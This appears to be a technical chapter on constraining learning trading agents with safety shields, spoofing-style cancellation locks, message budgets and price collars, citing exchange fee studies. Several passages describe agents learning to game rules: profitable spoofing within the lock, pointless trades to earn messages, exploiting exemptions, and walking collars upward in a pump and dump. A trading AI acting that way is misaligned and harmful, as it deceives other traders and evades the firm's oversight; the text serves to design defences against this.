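With one second left and only a free bid in the book, the agent cancels the bid at its next move. If its sell order is also live, the market can fill that order before the agent moves, which locks the bid. With three seconds left, a fill blocks the agent's next three cancellations, and it needs the third. With four seconds left, the lock ends just in time for the agent to cancel the bid, provided the agent withdraws the rest of its sell order so that another fill cannot restart the lock.

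For W = 180, the same calculation gives 15:47:00. From then on, the shield blocks the agent from adding the sell order while the bid is live. If both are already live as 15:47 approaches, the shield permits only actions that remove one of them. A check for present violations alone would accept both orders and detect the conflict only after the fill, when the agent could no longer avoid it.

The result depends heavily on how the limit is modelled. If a risk manager can lower it without warning, the opponent in the game can lower it straight after any fill. Having both orders live is then a losing state all day, so the shield never permits it. Alternatively, the firm could exempt cancellations that the position limit requires. This removes the conflict but lets the agent display large bids just before 15:50 and withdraw them under the exemption.

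A computer can solve such a game in time proportional to its number of states and transitions, according to *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (2019). With 183 automaton states, 61 possible holdings, a sell order that is either live or not, and 181 clock values, there are about 4 million states, which is manageable. Tracking a second large display would multiply this by 183, to about 740 million. A developer would then need a coarser model, such as one with ten-second steps, and its rounding must never shorten a lock.

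### From circuits to learning agents

Bloem and colleagues invented shield synthesis for hardware designs that were too complex to prove correct. They required that the design and the shield together always obey the rules, and that the shield change the design's output only when necessary and as little as possible.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues extended the method to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). A shield placed before the agent gives it a list of permitted actions, which is an action mask computed by looking ahead. A shield placed after the agent replaces a prohibited action with a permitted one. The researchers proved that their shield blocks an action only if that action could lead, in some environment consistent with the model, to a violation that the shield could no longer prevent.

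One of their examples closely resembles the 15:47 cut-off. A water tank must stay below 100 litres, and its valve, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds, letting in up to 2 litres a second. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, even though the tank would not overflow immediately. The game had 602 states, and building the shield took less than a second.

Shielded agents never broke the rules in any of the four domains, and they received at least as much reward as unshielded ones. In a driving simulation, the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the shield did not change the score. These tasks were small or had simple rules, so the researchers could write accurate models of them, which is harder to do for an order book.

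The method also assumes that the agent can observe the shield's state. A trading agent's inputs therefore need to include the number of seconds left on each lock. Otherwise two situations with different permitted actions look the same to the agent, and it cannot learn to plan around the lock.

Shields remain uncommon in practice. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, blame the lack of convenient software and the expertise needed to write a formal model. Their Python library converts a model and a safety formula into an action mask that works with standard training programs, but the developer must still supply the model. When no action meets the required level of safety, the library permits the least risky ones. A trading firm may do better to stop the agent and call a person, since the least risky order can still be unlawful.

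### When fills are random

A shield that guards against the worst possible series of fills can block a lot of ordinary trading. Probabilistic shields instead allow a small chance of violation. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of an action as the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold.

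Suppose the 5-lot sell order has a 0.1 per cent chance of filling in any second. After 15:47, leaving both orders live for one more second carries a risk of 0.1 per cent, because the agent can remove the bid at its next move unless the fill comes first. A shield with a threshold of 1 per cent permits this. A second later, it permits it again. An agent that keeps both orders live for all 180 seconds faces a total risk of

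1 − 0.999^180 = 16.5%

although no single action ever exceeded the threshold. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, identify this as a general weakness of standard probabilistic shields, which judge each action separately and therefore do not guarantee any overall level of safety.

They also prove that no probabilistic shield can both keep the overall risk of a violation within the permitted level and never interfere with a safe agent. Suppose the market is equally likely to rise or fall, an agent can take an action certain to break the rule in either case, and the permitted risk is 50 per cent. An agent that takes the action only in a rising market, or only in a falling one, is within the limit. An agent that takes it in both always breaks the rule. The shield observes only what happened today, so it cannot distinguish this third agent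 from the other two, and to keep it within the limit the shield has to interfere with at least one of the safe agents.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues handle the cumulative risk with a violation budget, which the shield reduces as the agent takes risks. With a budget of 1 per cent, the agent in the example could leave both orders live for ten seconds after 15:47. Their shield also allows for uncertainty about the probabilities, which the developer estimates from data. If the data are compatible with a fill probability between 0.07 and 0.13 per cent per second, the shield uses 0.13, and the agent could leave both orders live for only seven seconds. More data would narrow the range and give the agent more freedom.

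They prove that this shield admits every policy that is safe under the worst probabilities in the range. This is consistent with the impossibility result because their agent also has to specify how it divides the remaining budget among the possible next states. In the two-way market, the agent would have to commit in advance to spending its budget in a rising or a falling market, which gives the shield information that an ordinary shield lacks.

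A violation budget suits operational rules, where an occasional breach costs money, better than it suits conduct rules. A compliance officer would have trouble defending a system designed to allow a 1 per cent chance that the firm breaches a market-abuse rule, even if the human traders it replaced breached it more often.

### Trading rules in formal logic

Very few specifications of spoofing or layering in temporal logic, if any, have been published. Most formal work on trading concerns exchanges rather than traders. Sarswat and Singh (2019), in *Formal verification of trading in financial markets*, formalized properties that regulators require when an exchange matches buyers with sellers, such as fairness, so that a computer can check proofs about them. Garg and Sarswat (2022), in *The Design and Regulation of Exchanges*, found three properties that completely determine which trades a continuous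 market should produce from a given series of orders. They used these properties to build a program that is guaranteed to detect an exchange's matching errors in its trade logs. Garg and Sarswat (2024), in *Efficient and Verified Continuous Double Auctions*, cut the time to process ten million orders from a few days to a couple of minutes. *Double Auctions* (2024) reports a similar check on real data from an exchange.

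Order matching is unusually easy to formalise because the exchange's records contain everything the rules refer to. Rules on a trader's conduct are closer to some bank compliance policies. In one example from *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (2017), a customer who transfers more than $2,000 may make no further transactions until the bank has reported that transfer. A rule that a trader may not cancel an order until the lock ends has the same structure. However, the paper uses these policies to test monitoring software, which can only detect breaches, not prevent them.

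*Internalizing Investment Mandates* (2026) combines logic with reinforcement learning for portfolio allocation. An investment mandate governs what a portfolio may contain, not the sequence in which an agent submits and cancels orders. A firm that wants a shield against spoofing will therefore have to write the formal rule itself, and its lawyers will have no accepted version to compare it with.

### Events outside the model

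The shield's guarantee does not cover events outside its model, such as orders from a second account at the same firm or orders displayed in a related futures contract. It also depends on the agent being able to sell unwanted lots immediately. If other traders withdraw their bids in a crash, the agent can be over its limit at 15:50 even though the shield worked as designed.

Alshiekh and colleagues construct shields so that any behaviour that contradicts the model counts as a win for the agent. This is reasonable for the synthesis, since nobody can plan for events the model excludes, but after such an event the shield may permit anything. A trading firm should have the program detect these events and stop new orders when one occurs.

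Delays cause the most common discrepancy. Suppose the sell order fills at 10:00:00.000, the agent cancels its bid at 10:00:00.002, and the report of the fill arrives at 10:00:00.005. The cancellation broke the rule, but the program approved it because the automaton was still in the Free state. Messages can also arrive in the wrong order. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) notes that a monitor then has to determine whether it has received every event from a given period before it can give a verdict.

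A developer can solve this by treating a live sell order as one that may already have filled. The agent must cancel the sell order and wait for the exchange to confirm the cancellation and report any earlier fills before it cancels the bid. This takes at least one extra round trip of messages, during which the bid stays exposed, and it moves the 15:47 cut-off slightly earlier.

### Intent and legitimate cancellations

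The legal definition of spoofing depends on intent, but the cancellation rule is based on a pattern of orders. One trader may display a bid, sell, and then cancel the bid because of unexpected news. Another may do the same after planning the cancellation from the start. If their orders and the rest of the market's orders are the same, a program that uses only the order record must treat both traders alike.

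An agent that waits until the lock ends and then cancels satisfies the rule, even if its developer designed it to mislead other traders. The rule may also block conduct that the law permits. Under the US futures regulator's guidance, reckless trading is not a spoofing violation, and Byrd infers that inadvertent spoofing by an unconstrained learning agent might not be one either. He still argues for codifying best practices, because spoofing disrupts fair trading.

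A precise formula would not necessarily match the law. Michael Coscia, a high-frequency trader convicted of spoofing, argued that the statutory definition was unconstitutionally vague. *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2020) recounts that the argument failed and his three-year prison sentence stood. The law also distinguishes between similar patterns of orders. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues model spoofing alongside pinging, in which a trader sends orders to probe for hidden demand, as strategies that share the same basic idea of manipulation but differ in legal standing.

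The firm should adopt the cancellation rule as its own policy, without claiming that it defines spoofing, and judge the rule by its effects. Suppose a false bid lets the agent sell 5 lots one tick higher, for a gain of 5 tick-lots (one tick-lot is one tick of price on one lot). The lock leaves its 30-lot bid exposed. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the price falls and the whole bid fills at a loss of 2 ticks per lot, the expected loss is 0.1 × 30 × 2 = 6 tick-lots, which exceeds the gain. If W is so short that the chance is only 1 per cent, the expected loss is 0.6 tick-lots and the scheme is still profitable. The firm should therefore choose W by estimating how likely the false bid is to fill, taking into account that bids further from the best price are less likely to fill.

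The most serious practical objection to the rule is that it exposes honest traders to the same risk. A market maker routinely cancels orders after a fill, because the fill changes its holdings and may mean that the price is moving. If it sells at its ask and bad news then lowers the price by 10 ticks, a locked 30-lot bid can cost it 300 tick-lots. The size threshold partly addresses this by exempting market makers that quote fewer than 30 lots. The rule could also permit changes that make the displayed order more likely to trade, such as raising the bid's price without reducing its size. A market maker often wants to do this after selling into a rising market, whereas a spoofer wants to withdraw the order. Neither measure helps a large market maker when the price falls.

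A stricter rule would prohibit any order on the other side, including a market order, while a large display is live. The program would then need no timer and hardly any memory. But the rule would also prevent large two-sided quoting, so it is better suited to an agent whose task is to buy or sell a fixed quantity than to one that makes markets.

Human reviewers can consider context that the automaton lacks, such as the news that prompted a cancellation. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, propose requiring human approval where the risk is high and permitting more autonomy where it is low. But a reviewer cannot approve each cancellation in a market that moves in milliseconds. Reviewers can instead examine blocked cancellations and suspicious sequences afterwards, and approve changes to W or the size threshold before they take effect. The agent should not be able to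 loosen those settings. *AllPath* (2026) describes a deployed language-model trading agent with a similar restriction. The agent can revise its own strategy, for instance by tightening a stop-loss, but fixed code prevents it from giving itself permission to trade without human confirmation.

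## Capping messages and cancellations

An agent can obey the lock on large displayed orders and still send thousands of small ones that it cancels moments later. Each submission, change and cancellation is a message that the exchange's computers must process and other traders' systems must read. Many exchanges limit this traffic by comparing the messages a firm sends with the trades it makes.

### The order-to-trade ratio

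Exchanges count this ratio in different ways. The EU's method is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/566* (2016), which lawyers and traders usually call RTS 9. It uses two ratios:

By number: (number of orders / number of transactions) − 1

By volume: (volume of orders / volume of transactions) − 1

"Orders" here includes later messages about an order. *ANNEX Counting methodology for orders set out for each type*, published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), sets out how each message is counted. A new limit order and a cancellation each count as one. A modification counts as two because it amounts to a cancellation and a new order. An order that must trade at once or not at all counts as one if it trades and two if it is cancelled. Under the FCA's *Article 3 Methodology*, a firm exceeds the limit if either ratio passes the maximum for one instrument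 during one trading session, including the auctions.

A program has to track both ratios. Suppose an agent submits and cancels 20 bids for 30 lots each, and trades 1 lot with another order. It has sent 41 messages for one trade, so its ratio by number is 40. By volume, counting only the submissions, it has ordered 601 lots and traded 1 lot, so that ratio is 600.

As of October 2026, there was no known repeal of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/566*, but a firm should check the current consolidated text before relying on the details. The UK kept its own version when it left the EU, and the two texts can diverge.

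*Revision of Order-to-Trade Ratio (OTR) framework* (2026), from the Indian securities regulator SEBI, has required exchanges since 6 April to penalise high ratios of algorithmic orders to trades, but it exempts orders within 0.75 per cent of the last traded price. For options on equities, the exempt band is now 40 per cent of the last price or 20 rupees either way, whichever is wider. The band for options was previously 0.75 per cent as well, according to MSEI, an Indian exchange. For an option that last traded at 30 rupees, the exempt range has therefore grown from about 0.2 rupees on either side to 20. Algorithmic orders from designated market makers are also exempt when they are for market making. A program that enforces the Indian rule has to classify each order by its price before counting it, which the European rule does not require.

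### A message budget

The ratio describes what has already happened, and an agent needs to know what it may do next. Rearranging the formula by number gives

messages sent ≤ (cap + 1) × trades

With a cap of 50 and 10 trades, the agent may send at most 510 messages. Suppose it has sent 480 and has 20 live orders. It could send 30 more, but if it spent them all on new orders it could not cancel anything without breaking the cap. The program should therefore reserve one cancellation for every live order:

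free messages = (cap + 1) × trades − messages sent − live orders

That leaves 510 − 480 − 20 = 10 free messages. Each new order uses two, one to submit it and one to cancel it later, so the agent can place five.

| Event | Messages counted | Change in free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Agent submits a limit order | 1 | −2 |
| Agent cancels a live order | 1 | 0 |
| Agent modifies a live order | 2 | −2 |
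| An immediate order fails to trade | 2 | −2 |
| A live order fills in one trade | 0 | +52 |

The program allows a submission or a modification only when at least two messages are free. Cancelling an order never reduces the number of free messages, because it uses the one already reserved. The agent can therefore cancel all its orders at any time without exceeding the cap.

As with a position limit, the program should be cautious, counting a message as soon as the agent sends it and a trade only when the exchange confirms it. *Throttling hyperactive robots* (Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard, 2017) describes the Norwegian scheme, which counted an order filled in several pieces as one executed order. Under a rule like this, a program that credited three partial fills of one order as three trades would add 153 messages to the budget instead of 51.

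The exchange calculates the ratio for the member firm, so agents at the same firm share one budget for each instrument, even if they use different accounts. The firm can divide the budget among them in advance or have one program approve all their messages.

Before the session's first trade, the formula divides by zero and the budget is empty, so a strict program would never let the agent begin. The firm has to grant a starting allowance without knowing whether trades will follow. If the allowance is 100 messages and the agent uses them all for a single trade, its ratio is 99. A program can enforce this ratio only once the agent has traded enough, whereas it can enforce a position limit from the first order of the day. The firm should keep the allowance small and find out how the exchange treats a session with few or no trades.

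### Why cancellations should stay open

An annulled trade can still put the agent over the limit. If the exchange annuls one of the ten trades, the maximum falls from 510 messages to 459, but the agent has already sent 480. The program should then block new orders, keep sending cancellations, and record the breach.

Blocking cancellations would usually cost more than paying a charge for excess orders. If each of the 20 live orders is a bid for 5 lots, the agent could buy 100 lots in a falling market. At a loss of 10 ticks per lot, that is 1,000 tick-lots, while the highest charge for an excess order in Italy's 2012 scheme was 2.5 euro cents. Deterring spoofing justifies that kind of exposure in the lock on large displays, but a shortage of messages does not.

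### Planning with a limited budget

The agent has to observe how many messages it has left, just as it has to observe the time left on a lock. Suppose an order is worth $1 now, and there is an 80 per cent chance of an opportunity worth $3 later in the session. With 60 free messages, the agent can take both. With only two, it should wait, because the later order has an expected value of $2.40. If the agent could not observe its budget, a mask would still keep it within the cap, but it could not learn to save messages for when they are worth more.

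The agent also needs to observe the time left, because unused messages expire at the end of the session. Just before the close, an agent that has been saving messages has a reason to send any order with even a small expected profit, which may cause a burst of traffic. An agent that used up its budget too early cannot update its quotes, so it must leave them at old prices or withdraw them. The firm can reduce both problems by releasing the budget gradually through the day.

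A rolling window can put an agent in breach without any action on its part. Suppose the window is one hour and the agent trades once at 10:00 and sends 40 messages at 10:30. At 11:00 the trade drops out of the window, leaving the agent with 40 messages and no trades. If messages and trades are counted from the start of the session instead, neither total can fall unless a trade is annulled, so the agent otherwise keeps the messages it had reserved.

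### Trading to earn messages

Each trade adds 51 messages to the budget, which gives the agent a reason to trade just to gain messages. In a stock with a bid of 100.00 and an ask of 100.01, it can buy one share and immediately sell it, losing one cent plus fees. The two trades add 102 messages and use two, so the agent gains 100, enough for 50 new orders and their cancellations. If each of those orders has an expected profit of a tenth of a cent, the 50 together are worth 5 cents, and the round trip is profitable as long as the fees are below 4 cents.

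As with spoofing, the agent can learn to do this without being programmed to, because accepting a small loss leads to states with higher rewards. Each trade is with a genuine trader, so a check for self-matches doesn't flag it. But the trades inflate reported volume and serve no investment purpose.

The European ratio by volume makes the scheme less useful. If the cap by volume is also 50, two one-share trades let the agent order only 102 more shares, about enough for one order of 100 shares. Oslo's exchange dealt with the problem by ignoring executed orders worth less than 500 kroner, so an order in a stock priced at 50 kroner had to trade at least 10 shares to count.

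A firm can set a similar minimum in its own budget, even when the exchange has none. It can also combine the ratio with a fixed maximum, such as the smaller of 400 messages and 51 × trades. Trades after the eighth then don't raise the limit. The agent still has an incentive to make the first eight trades to get more messages, so the firm should also look for small trades that the agent quickly reverses.

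### Other ways to cap the traffic

A ratio restricts messages per trade over a whole session and does not control when the agent sends them. Other caps address different parts of the problem:

| Limit | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|
| Ratio of 50 per session | Spend all its free messages within one second |
| 10 messages a second | Send 288,000 messages in eight hours without a trade |
| 200 cancellations per session | Move unwanted orders far from the market instead of cancelling them |
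| Minimum resting time of one second | Place any number of orders and cancel each after 1.01 seconds |

A cap on messages per second protects the exchange's systems best, and it gives the agent no reason to make pointless trades. But it can also delay the agent when it needs to withdraw its orders. At 10 messages a second, cancelling 20 orders one at a time takes two seconds. The firm should apply the cap only to new orders and modifications, or cancel everything with a single message if the exchange offers one.

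A cap on cancellations, such as the throttle that Nandi and colleagues built into TradeGauntlet, more directly targets orders that the sender never meant to trade. It is safest when the program enforces it at submission by reserving one cancellation for each live order. If the cap is 200 and the agent has cancelled 185 orders and has 12 live, it may place only three more. When a live order fills, its reserved cancellation becomes available again. Modifications that make an order less likely to trade must also count as cancellations, or the agent can avoid the cap by repricing.

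A minimum resting time is like the lock on large displays, but it applies to every order and starts at submission. It stops an agent from cancelling an order before anyone can trade with it. Like the lock, it may lead honest market makers to quote wider spreads or smaller sizes in a fast market.

### What happened when exchanges charged for messages

Most evidence on the effects of limiting messages comes from exchanges that charged fees for high ratios of messages to trades. A firm willing to pay could keep sending messages, so the fees resemble penalties more than hard limits. People had designed the algorithms that traded in these markets, and none of the studies tested a learning agent. The studies do show which orders firms give up when messages become expensive.

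Researchers have studied four schemes in particular detail:

| Scheme | Counting period | Orders exempt from the fee or the count |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, April 2012 | Day | None |
| Oslo, September 2012 | Month | Orders that rest for over a second; changes that improve price or volume; immediate-or-nothing orders |
| India, October 2009 | Day | None |
| India, July 2012 | Day | Non-algorithmic orders; market makers' orders; orders within 1 per cent of the last price |

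All three research teams compared the change in securities that the fee affected with the change in similar securities that it affected less or not at all. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any influence that acts equally on both groups, such as a fall in the whole market.

**Italy.** The Milan exchange charged one euro cent for each order above 100 per trade, rising to 2.5 cents above 1,000, up to €1,000 per firm per day. Friederich and Payne (2015), in *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*, compared 51 Italian stocks with 51 stocks from five other European countries over the two months before and after the fee began. Depth fell by about 20 per cent at the best prices and by about 30 per cent across the best five price levels. Spreads did not change significantly relative to the comparison stocks. Jørgensen and colleagues cite this study as finding a 15 per cent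 rise in spreads, which does not match the accepted version of the paper. The average price movement over ten trades rose by about 45 per cent, so large orders became more expensive to execute. Total depth across all the electronic exchanges where the stocks traded also fell, so the missing orders had not simply moved from Milan to the others.

Very few firms caused these changes. Friederich and Payne cite research by the Italian regulator, which found that only three of roughly 90 member firms had consistently exceeded the threshold before the fee. The average daily ratio, previously between 30 and 200, fell to 10 or less, and the exchange collected almost nothing in fees. Friederich and Payne suspect that the firms feared further action by the regulator more than a charge of €1,000 a day. If so, the fee worked more like a hard cap than its size would suggest.

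The Italian data show no general inflation of trades, as the number of trades per stock fell by about 8 per cent relative to the comparison group. One or two firms could still have made pointless trades without raising the market-wide total, and the researchers could not check this because they could not see which firm had sent each order.

Oslo's stock exchange charged 0.05 kroner for each message above a monthly ratio of 70. Jørgensen and colleagues compared stocks whose ratios had exceeded 50 earlier in the year with those whose ratios had stayed lower. The first group's average ratio fell by about 11 relative to the second's, but the difference was not statistically significant. Spreads, depth and volatility did not change significantly either. Quoted spreads in Oslo narrowed slightly compared with those for the same stocks on rival exchanges.

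The clearest sign that members responded to the fee is in their individual records. Member ratios in a stock that had exceeded 50 in May were on average 36 per cent lower in September, while lower ratios rose by an average of 54 per cent. Some of this would have happened without the fee, because extreme values tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. There is also little evidence that members managed their budgets within the month. Ratios that were high in the first half of September fell by an average of only 3 per cent in the second half, and the median change was zero. The finding that market quality held up therefore partly reflects how mild the intervention was.

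In *When is the Order to Trade fee effective?*, Aggarwal, Panchapagesan and Thomas studied two fees on derivatives at India's National Stock Exchange. The exchange introduced the first in 2009 because large numbers of orders that rarely traded were slowing its systems. Regulators required the second in 2012 out of concern about algorithmic trading. The researchers matched futures on individual stocks with the shares of similar companies that had no futures, using 39 pairs for the first fee and 41 for the second.

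After the first fee, the average ratio in the futures fell by 4.2, from about 26. The quoted half-spread narrowed by 5.8 basis points (hundredths of a per cent), from about 19, and depth rose by 14 to 15 per cent. Traders who supplied quotes also lost less to price moves immediately after their trades. The second fee had no significant effect on the overall ratio and little effect on liquidity. The share of futures orders more than 1 per cent from the last price fell by 13 percentage points, which is consistent with traders having moved their orders into the exempt band.

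The second Indian result is less reliable than the first because regulators were about to remove 23 of the 41 stocks from derivatives trading. The researchers adjusted for this, but the pending removal could have changed how people traded those stocks. In both cases, the matching also left out most of the largest stocks because no similar companies without futures existed.

### How the design of a cap changes its effect

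Jørgensen and colleagues attribute the difference between Oslo and Italy to Oslo's exemptions. When the price rises by one tick, a market maker raises both its bid and its ask. The higher bid improves the price available to sellers, so Oslo did not count it. Only the change to the ask could count, and only if the order had rested for less than a second. In Italy, every order a market maker entered counted against its allowance. The American exchange DirectEdge had an experience similar to Italy's. It introduced a monthly threshold of 100 messages per trade in June 2012 and dropped it after three months because it concluded the scheme discouraged firms from posting orders at several price levels.

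Exemptions cannot be the whole explanation, since the Indian fee of 2009 had none and liquidity improved. Aggarwal and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on which traders cut their messages. In India, order-to-trade ratios fell significantly for a mixed group of retail traders, informal fund managers and others, but not for institutions or proprietary trading firms. In Italy, the few firms above the threshold were probably important suppliers of quotes. This account fits both countries, but the markets also differed in technology, competition and securities, and there are too few cases to separate these influences.

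Under a hard cap, a learning agent that makes markets would probably give up its more distant orders first when it runs short of messages. With a cap of 50, an order that trades with probability p uses 2 − p messages on average and raises the number allowed by 51p. An order at the best price, with a 20 per cent chance of trading, adds a net 8.4 messages to what the agent can send, while one several levels away, with a 1 per cent chance, uses up a net 1.5 or so. The break-even probability is 2/52, or 3.8 per cent. This is consistent with the larger fall in depth away from the best prices in Italy. If the firm wants the agent to keep supplying depth there, it has to allow a higher ratio or leave some of those orders out of its internal count, provided the exchange's own rule allows the extra messages.

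An exemption also gives a learning agent a boundary to exploit. Under Oslo's rule, a false bid does not count if it stays in the book for two seconds before the agent cancels it. India's current exemption covers orders within 0.75 per cent of the last price, where a false order is most likely to influence other traders. A firm that copies these exemptions to protect honest quoting still needs a separate rule for cancellations that follow a trade on the other side.

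## Setting price collars and size limits

A price collar is a band around a reference price, and the program rejects or corrects any order outside it. The earlier example kept a sell order within 0.5 per cent of the best bid, but a developer has to choose both the reference price and the width, replay past orders to count the collar's mistakes, and decide when to review it. Size limits also have to be chosen, tested on past orders and reviewed.

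A collar usually blocks only buy orders priced too high and sell orders priced too low. *Best Practices for Exchange Volatility Control Mechanisms* (2023), from the futures trade body FIA, gives an example from CME Group, a US futures exchange operator. With crude oil at $80.00 and a band of 50 cents, the exchange rejects bids above $80.50 and offers below $79.50. It accepts a bid at $70 because the bidder cannot end up overpaying.

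### Choosing a reference price

A reference price should follow real changes in value quickly, but a single trade or quote should not be able to move it far. These aims conflict. The last trade price is up to date, but one trade can change it. The midpoint moves with the quotes, including the agent's own. Nothing the agent does today can change yesterday's close, but that price may be badly out of date.

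Using an average as the reference price is a compromise, because the average lags when prices trend. The US stock market's limit up-limit down system prevents trades outside a band around the mean price of trades in the past five minutes. If a stock rises steadily from 100.00 to 101.00 over five minutes, the mean is about 100.50. A collar of 0.61 per cent around the mean would end at 101.11, only 0.11 per cent above the current price, so the lag removes most of the room for purchases.

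The reference also changes less often than the mean, because it moves only when the new mean is at least 1 per cent away from the old reference, according to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026). With a reference of $25.00 and a width of 5 per cent, the band runs from $23.75 to $26.25. If the mean rises to $25.20, the band stays where it is, so its upper edge is 4.2 per cent above the mean and its lower edge 5.8 per cent below. The 1 per cent threshold prevents constant small changes, but anyone who copies the rule should test the actual distances, not the nominal 5 per cent.

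US exchanges are due to start trading stocks overnight on 6 December 2026, with price bands that use different reference prices. *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), issued by the SEC, the US securities regulator, approves bands based on two fixed references: the official close and the last sale of at least a round lot (usually 100 shares) as of 7:45 p.m. The lower limit is 20 per cent below the lower of the two, and the upper limit is 20 per cent above the higher. If a stock closes at $50 and its last such sale is at $60 after an earnings report, the band runs from $40 to $72. The exchanges chose two references because evening news can make the close stale.

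A fixed reference price also makes sense when trading is thin, because a moving one would depend on very few trades. Overnight trading, for example, made up about 0.9 per cent of US share volume, according to an SEC staff analysis cited in Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026).

If an option last traded before a large move in the underlying future, its last price is useless as a reference. CME Group's *GCC Price Banding* describes how the exchange can instead use a theoretical price from an option-pricing model. For futures, the exchange starts the day with the previous settlement price, switches to an indicative opening price once it can calculate one, and then uses the last trade, the best bid or ask, or a theoretical value. A firm's program needs a similar list of fallbacks, and it needs to block the order when no reference is recent enough.

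### Fixed and adaptive widths

The simplest width is a fixed percentage, such as 1 per cent. The alternative is to let the width follow volatility, which is the standard deviation of price changes:

width = k × volatility over the horizon

The horizon is the time between when the reference price is set and when the order trades, during which the price can move away from the reference. If price changes in different minutes are independent, their variances add, so volatility grows with the square root of time. A daily volatility of 2 per cent over a 390-minute trading day is 2/√390, or 0.10 per cent a minute.

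| | Calm day | Volatile day |
|---|---|---|
| Daily volatility | 2% | 8% |
| One-minute volatility | 0.10% | 0.41% |
| Adaptive band, k = 6 | 0.61% | 2.43% |
| Fixed 1% band, in one-minute standard deviations | 9.9 | 2.5 |

The two collars treat the following buy orders differently:

| Price above the reference | Calm day | Volatile day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Both admit | Both admit |
| 0.8% | Fixed admits, adaptive blocks | Both admit |
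| 1.5% | Both block | Fixed blocks, adaptive admits |
| 3% | Both block | Both block |

On the calm day, an order 0.8 per cent above the reference is about eight standard deviations away and probably a mistake, but the fixed band allows it. On the volatile day, the fixed band blocks reasonable orders. If one-minute price changes followed a normal distribution, about five of that day's changes would exceed 1 per cent, and real prices make large moves more often than a normal distribution predicts. During such a move, the collar could reject orders at the market price from an agent trying to cut a losing position.

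The horizon has to match the age of the reference price. If that price may be five minutes old, the calm-day band is √5 times as wide as the one-minute band, or 1.36 per cent. A developer who wants a narrow collar therefore needs a more recent reference price.

The adaptive band also needs a floor and a ceiling:

width = min(ceiling, max(floor, k × volatility))

With a floor of 0.3 per cent and a ceiling of 3 per cent, the collar is 0.3 per cent instead of 0.15 when daily volatility is 0.5 per cent, and 3 per cent instead of 3.65 when daily volatility is 12 per cent. A percentage floor can be too tight for cheap stocks. For a stock at $2, a one-cent tick is 0.5 per cent, so the floor should also allow a few ticks. Similarly, the US overnight bands extend at least $3 from the reference price for stocks that closed at $1 or more, so a $10 stock has a range of $7 to $13 rather than $8 to $12.

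### Counting mistakes on past orders

To choose k, the developer can replay past orders through collars of different widths and count the sensible orders each one blocks and the bad orders it admits. The log does not record which orders were sensible or bad, but later prices provide some evidence.

FIA describes two cases in which CME paused trading in crude oil futures after an abrupt price move. On 20 April 2022, a trade at $102.32 would have moved the price by more than 50 cents within a millisecond. After a five-second pause, the market reopened at $102.45. On 28 April 2020, an order that would have traded at $11.76 caused a two-minute pause, and the market reopened at $11.82. Both times the market soon traded close to the price that had caused the pause, which suggests that neither price was a mistake.

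A developer can check each order that the collar would have blocked. If the market traded at the order's price or beyond it within the next few minutes, the block was probably wrong. This is only a rough test, because an order with a misplaced digit can coincide with a real price move.

Real errors are usually too rare to measure the second kind of mistake, so the developer has to create some, for example by misplacing a decimal point in a real order or using a price from ten minutes earlier. The results might look like this:

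| k | Sensible orders blocked, per 100,000 | Artificial errors admitted, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | 3 |
| 6 | 15 | 8 |
| 8 | 4 | 15 |

Suppose a wrongly blocked order costs $20, an erroneous order that gets through costs $20,000, and the agent makes two errors in every 100,000 orders. The expected cost per 100,000 orders is then $5,200 for k = 4, $3,500 for k = 6 and $6,080 for k = 8. If the agent makes only one error in a million orders, k = 8 is cheapest, at $380 against $460 for k = 6. The best width therefore depends on how often the agent errs. The firm knows least about this when the agent is new, so it is safer to start with a narrow collar and widen it as evidence accumulates.

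The developer should choose k using one set of days and check it on others, including some with violent price moves. The log must contain the orders that the old collar blocked. Otherwise, the test of a wider collar will include only orders that passed the narrower one, and the wider collar will look harmless.

A learning agent's log may also come from a policy that the firm no longer uses. After retraining, the developer should run the new policy in a simulator and count again. The simulation should include corrupted inputs, such as a frozen price feed, because an agent can respond to an unfamiliar observation with an order unlike any in its history.

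### When the agent moves its own limits

Suppose a collar allows purchases up to 1 per cent above the last trade. In a thin market, an agent that buys at the top of the band raises the reference price for its next order, so five such trades raise the price by 5.1 per cent without breaching the collar. The Stock Exchange of Thailand's *Trading Procedure* sets a band of 10 per cent around the last executed price, so two trades could raise the price by 21 per cent if no other limit applied. The pump and dump that Tsaknaki and colleagues' agent learned also works through small steps, so a collar that follows the last price would do little to stop it.

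An adaptive width adds a second loop, because the agent's own trades can raise measured volatility. Many programs estimate volatility with a weighted average:

new variance = λ × old variance + (1 − λ) × (latest one-minute price change)²

A λ close to 1 gives a slow estimate. Suppose the agent pushes the price up 0.5 per cent a minute for five minutes on the calm day. The band should stay at 0.61 per cent. Now suppose that daily volatility really rises from 2 to 8 per cent. The band should then widen to 2.43 per cent. The table shows what it does on average:

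| | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Band after the agent pushes the price for five minutes | 1.98% | 0.89% |
| Band 30 minutes after a real rise in volatility | 2.38% | 1.35% |

The slow estimate resists the agent better, but half an hour after a real change it still blocks many sensible orders.

The most direct remedy is to exclude trades and quotes by the agent and the firm's other agents when calculating the reference price and volatility. This only partly solves the problem, because other traders raise their own prices in response to the agent's purchases, and those prices stay in the data. If the agent accounts for most of the trading, too little data may remain for the calculation. In that case, the program should use a slower reference price or block the order.

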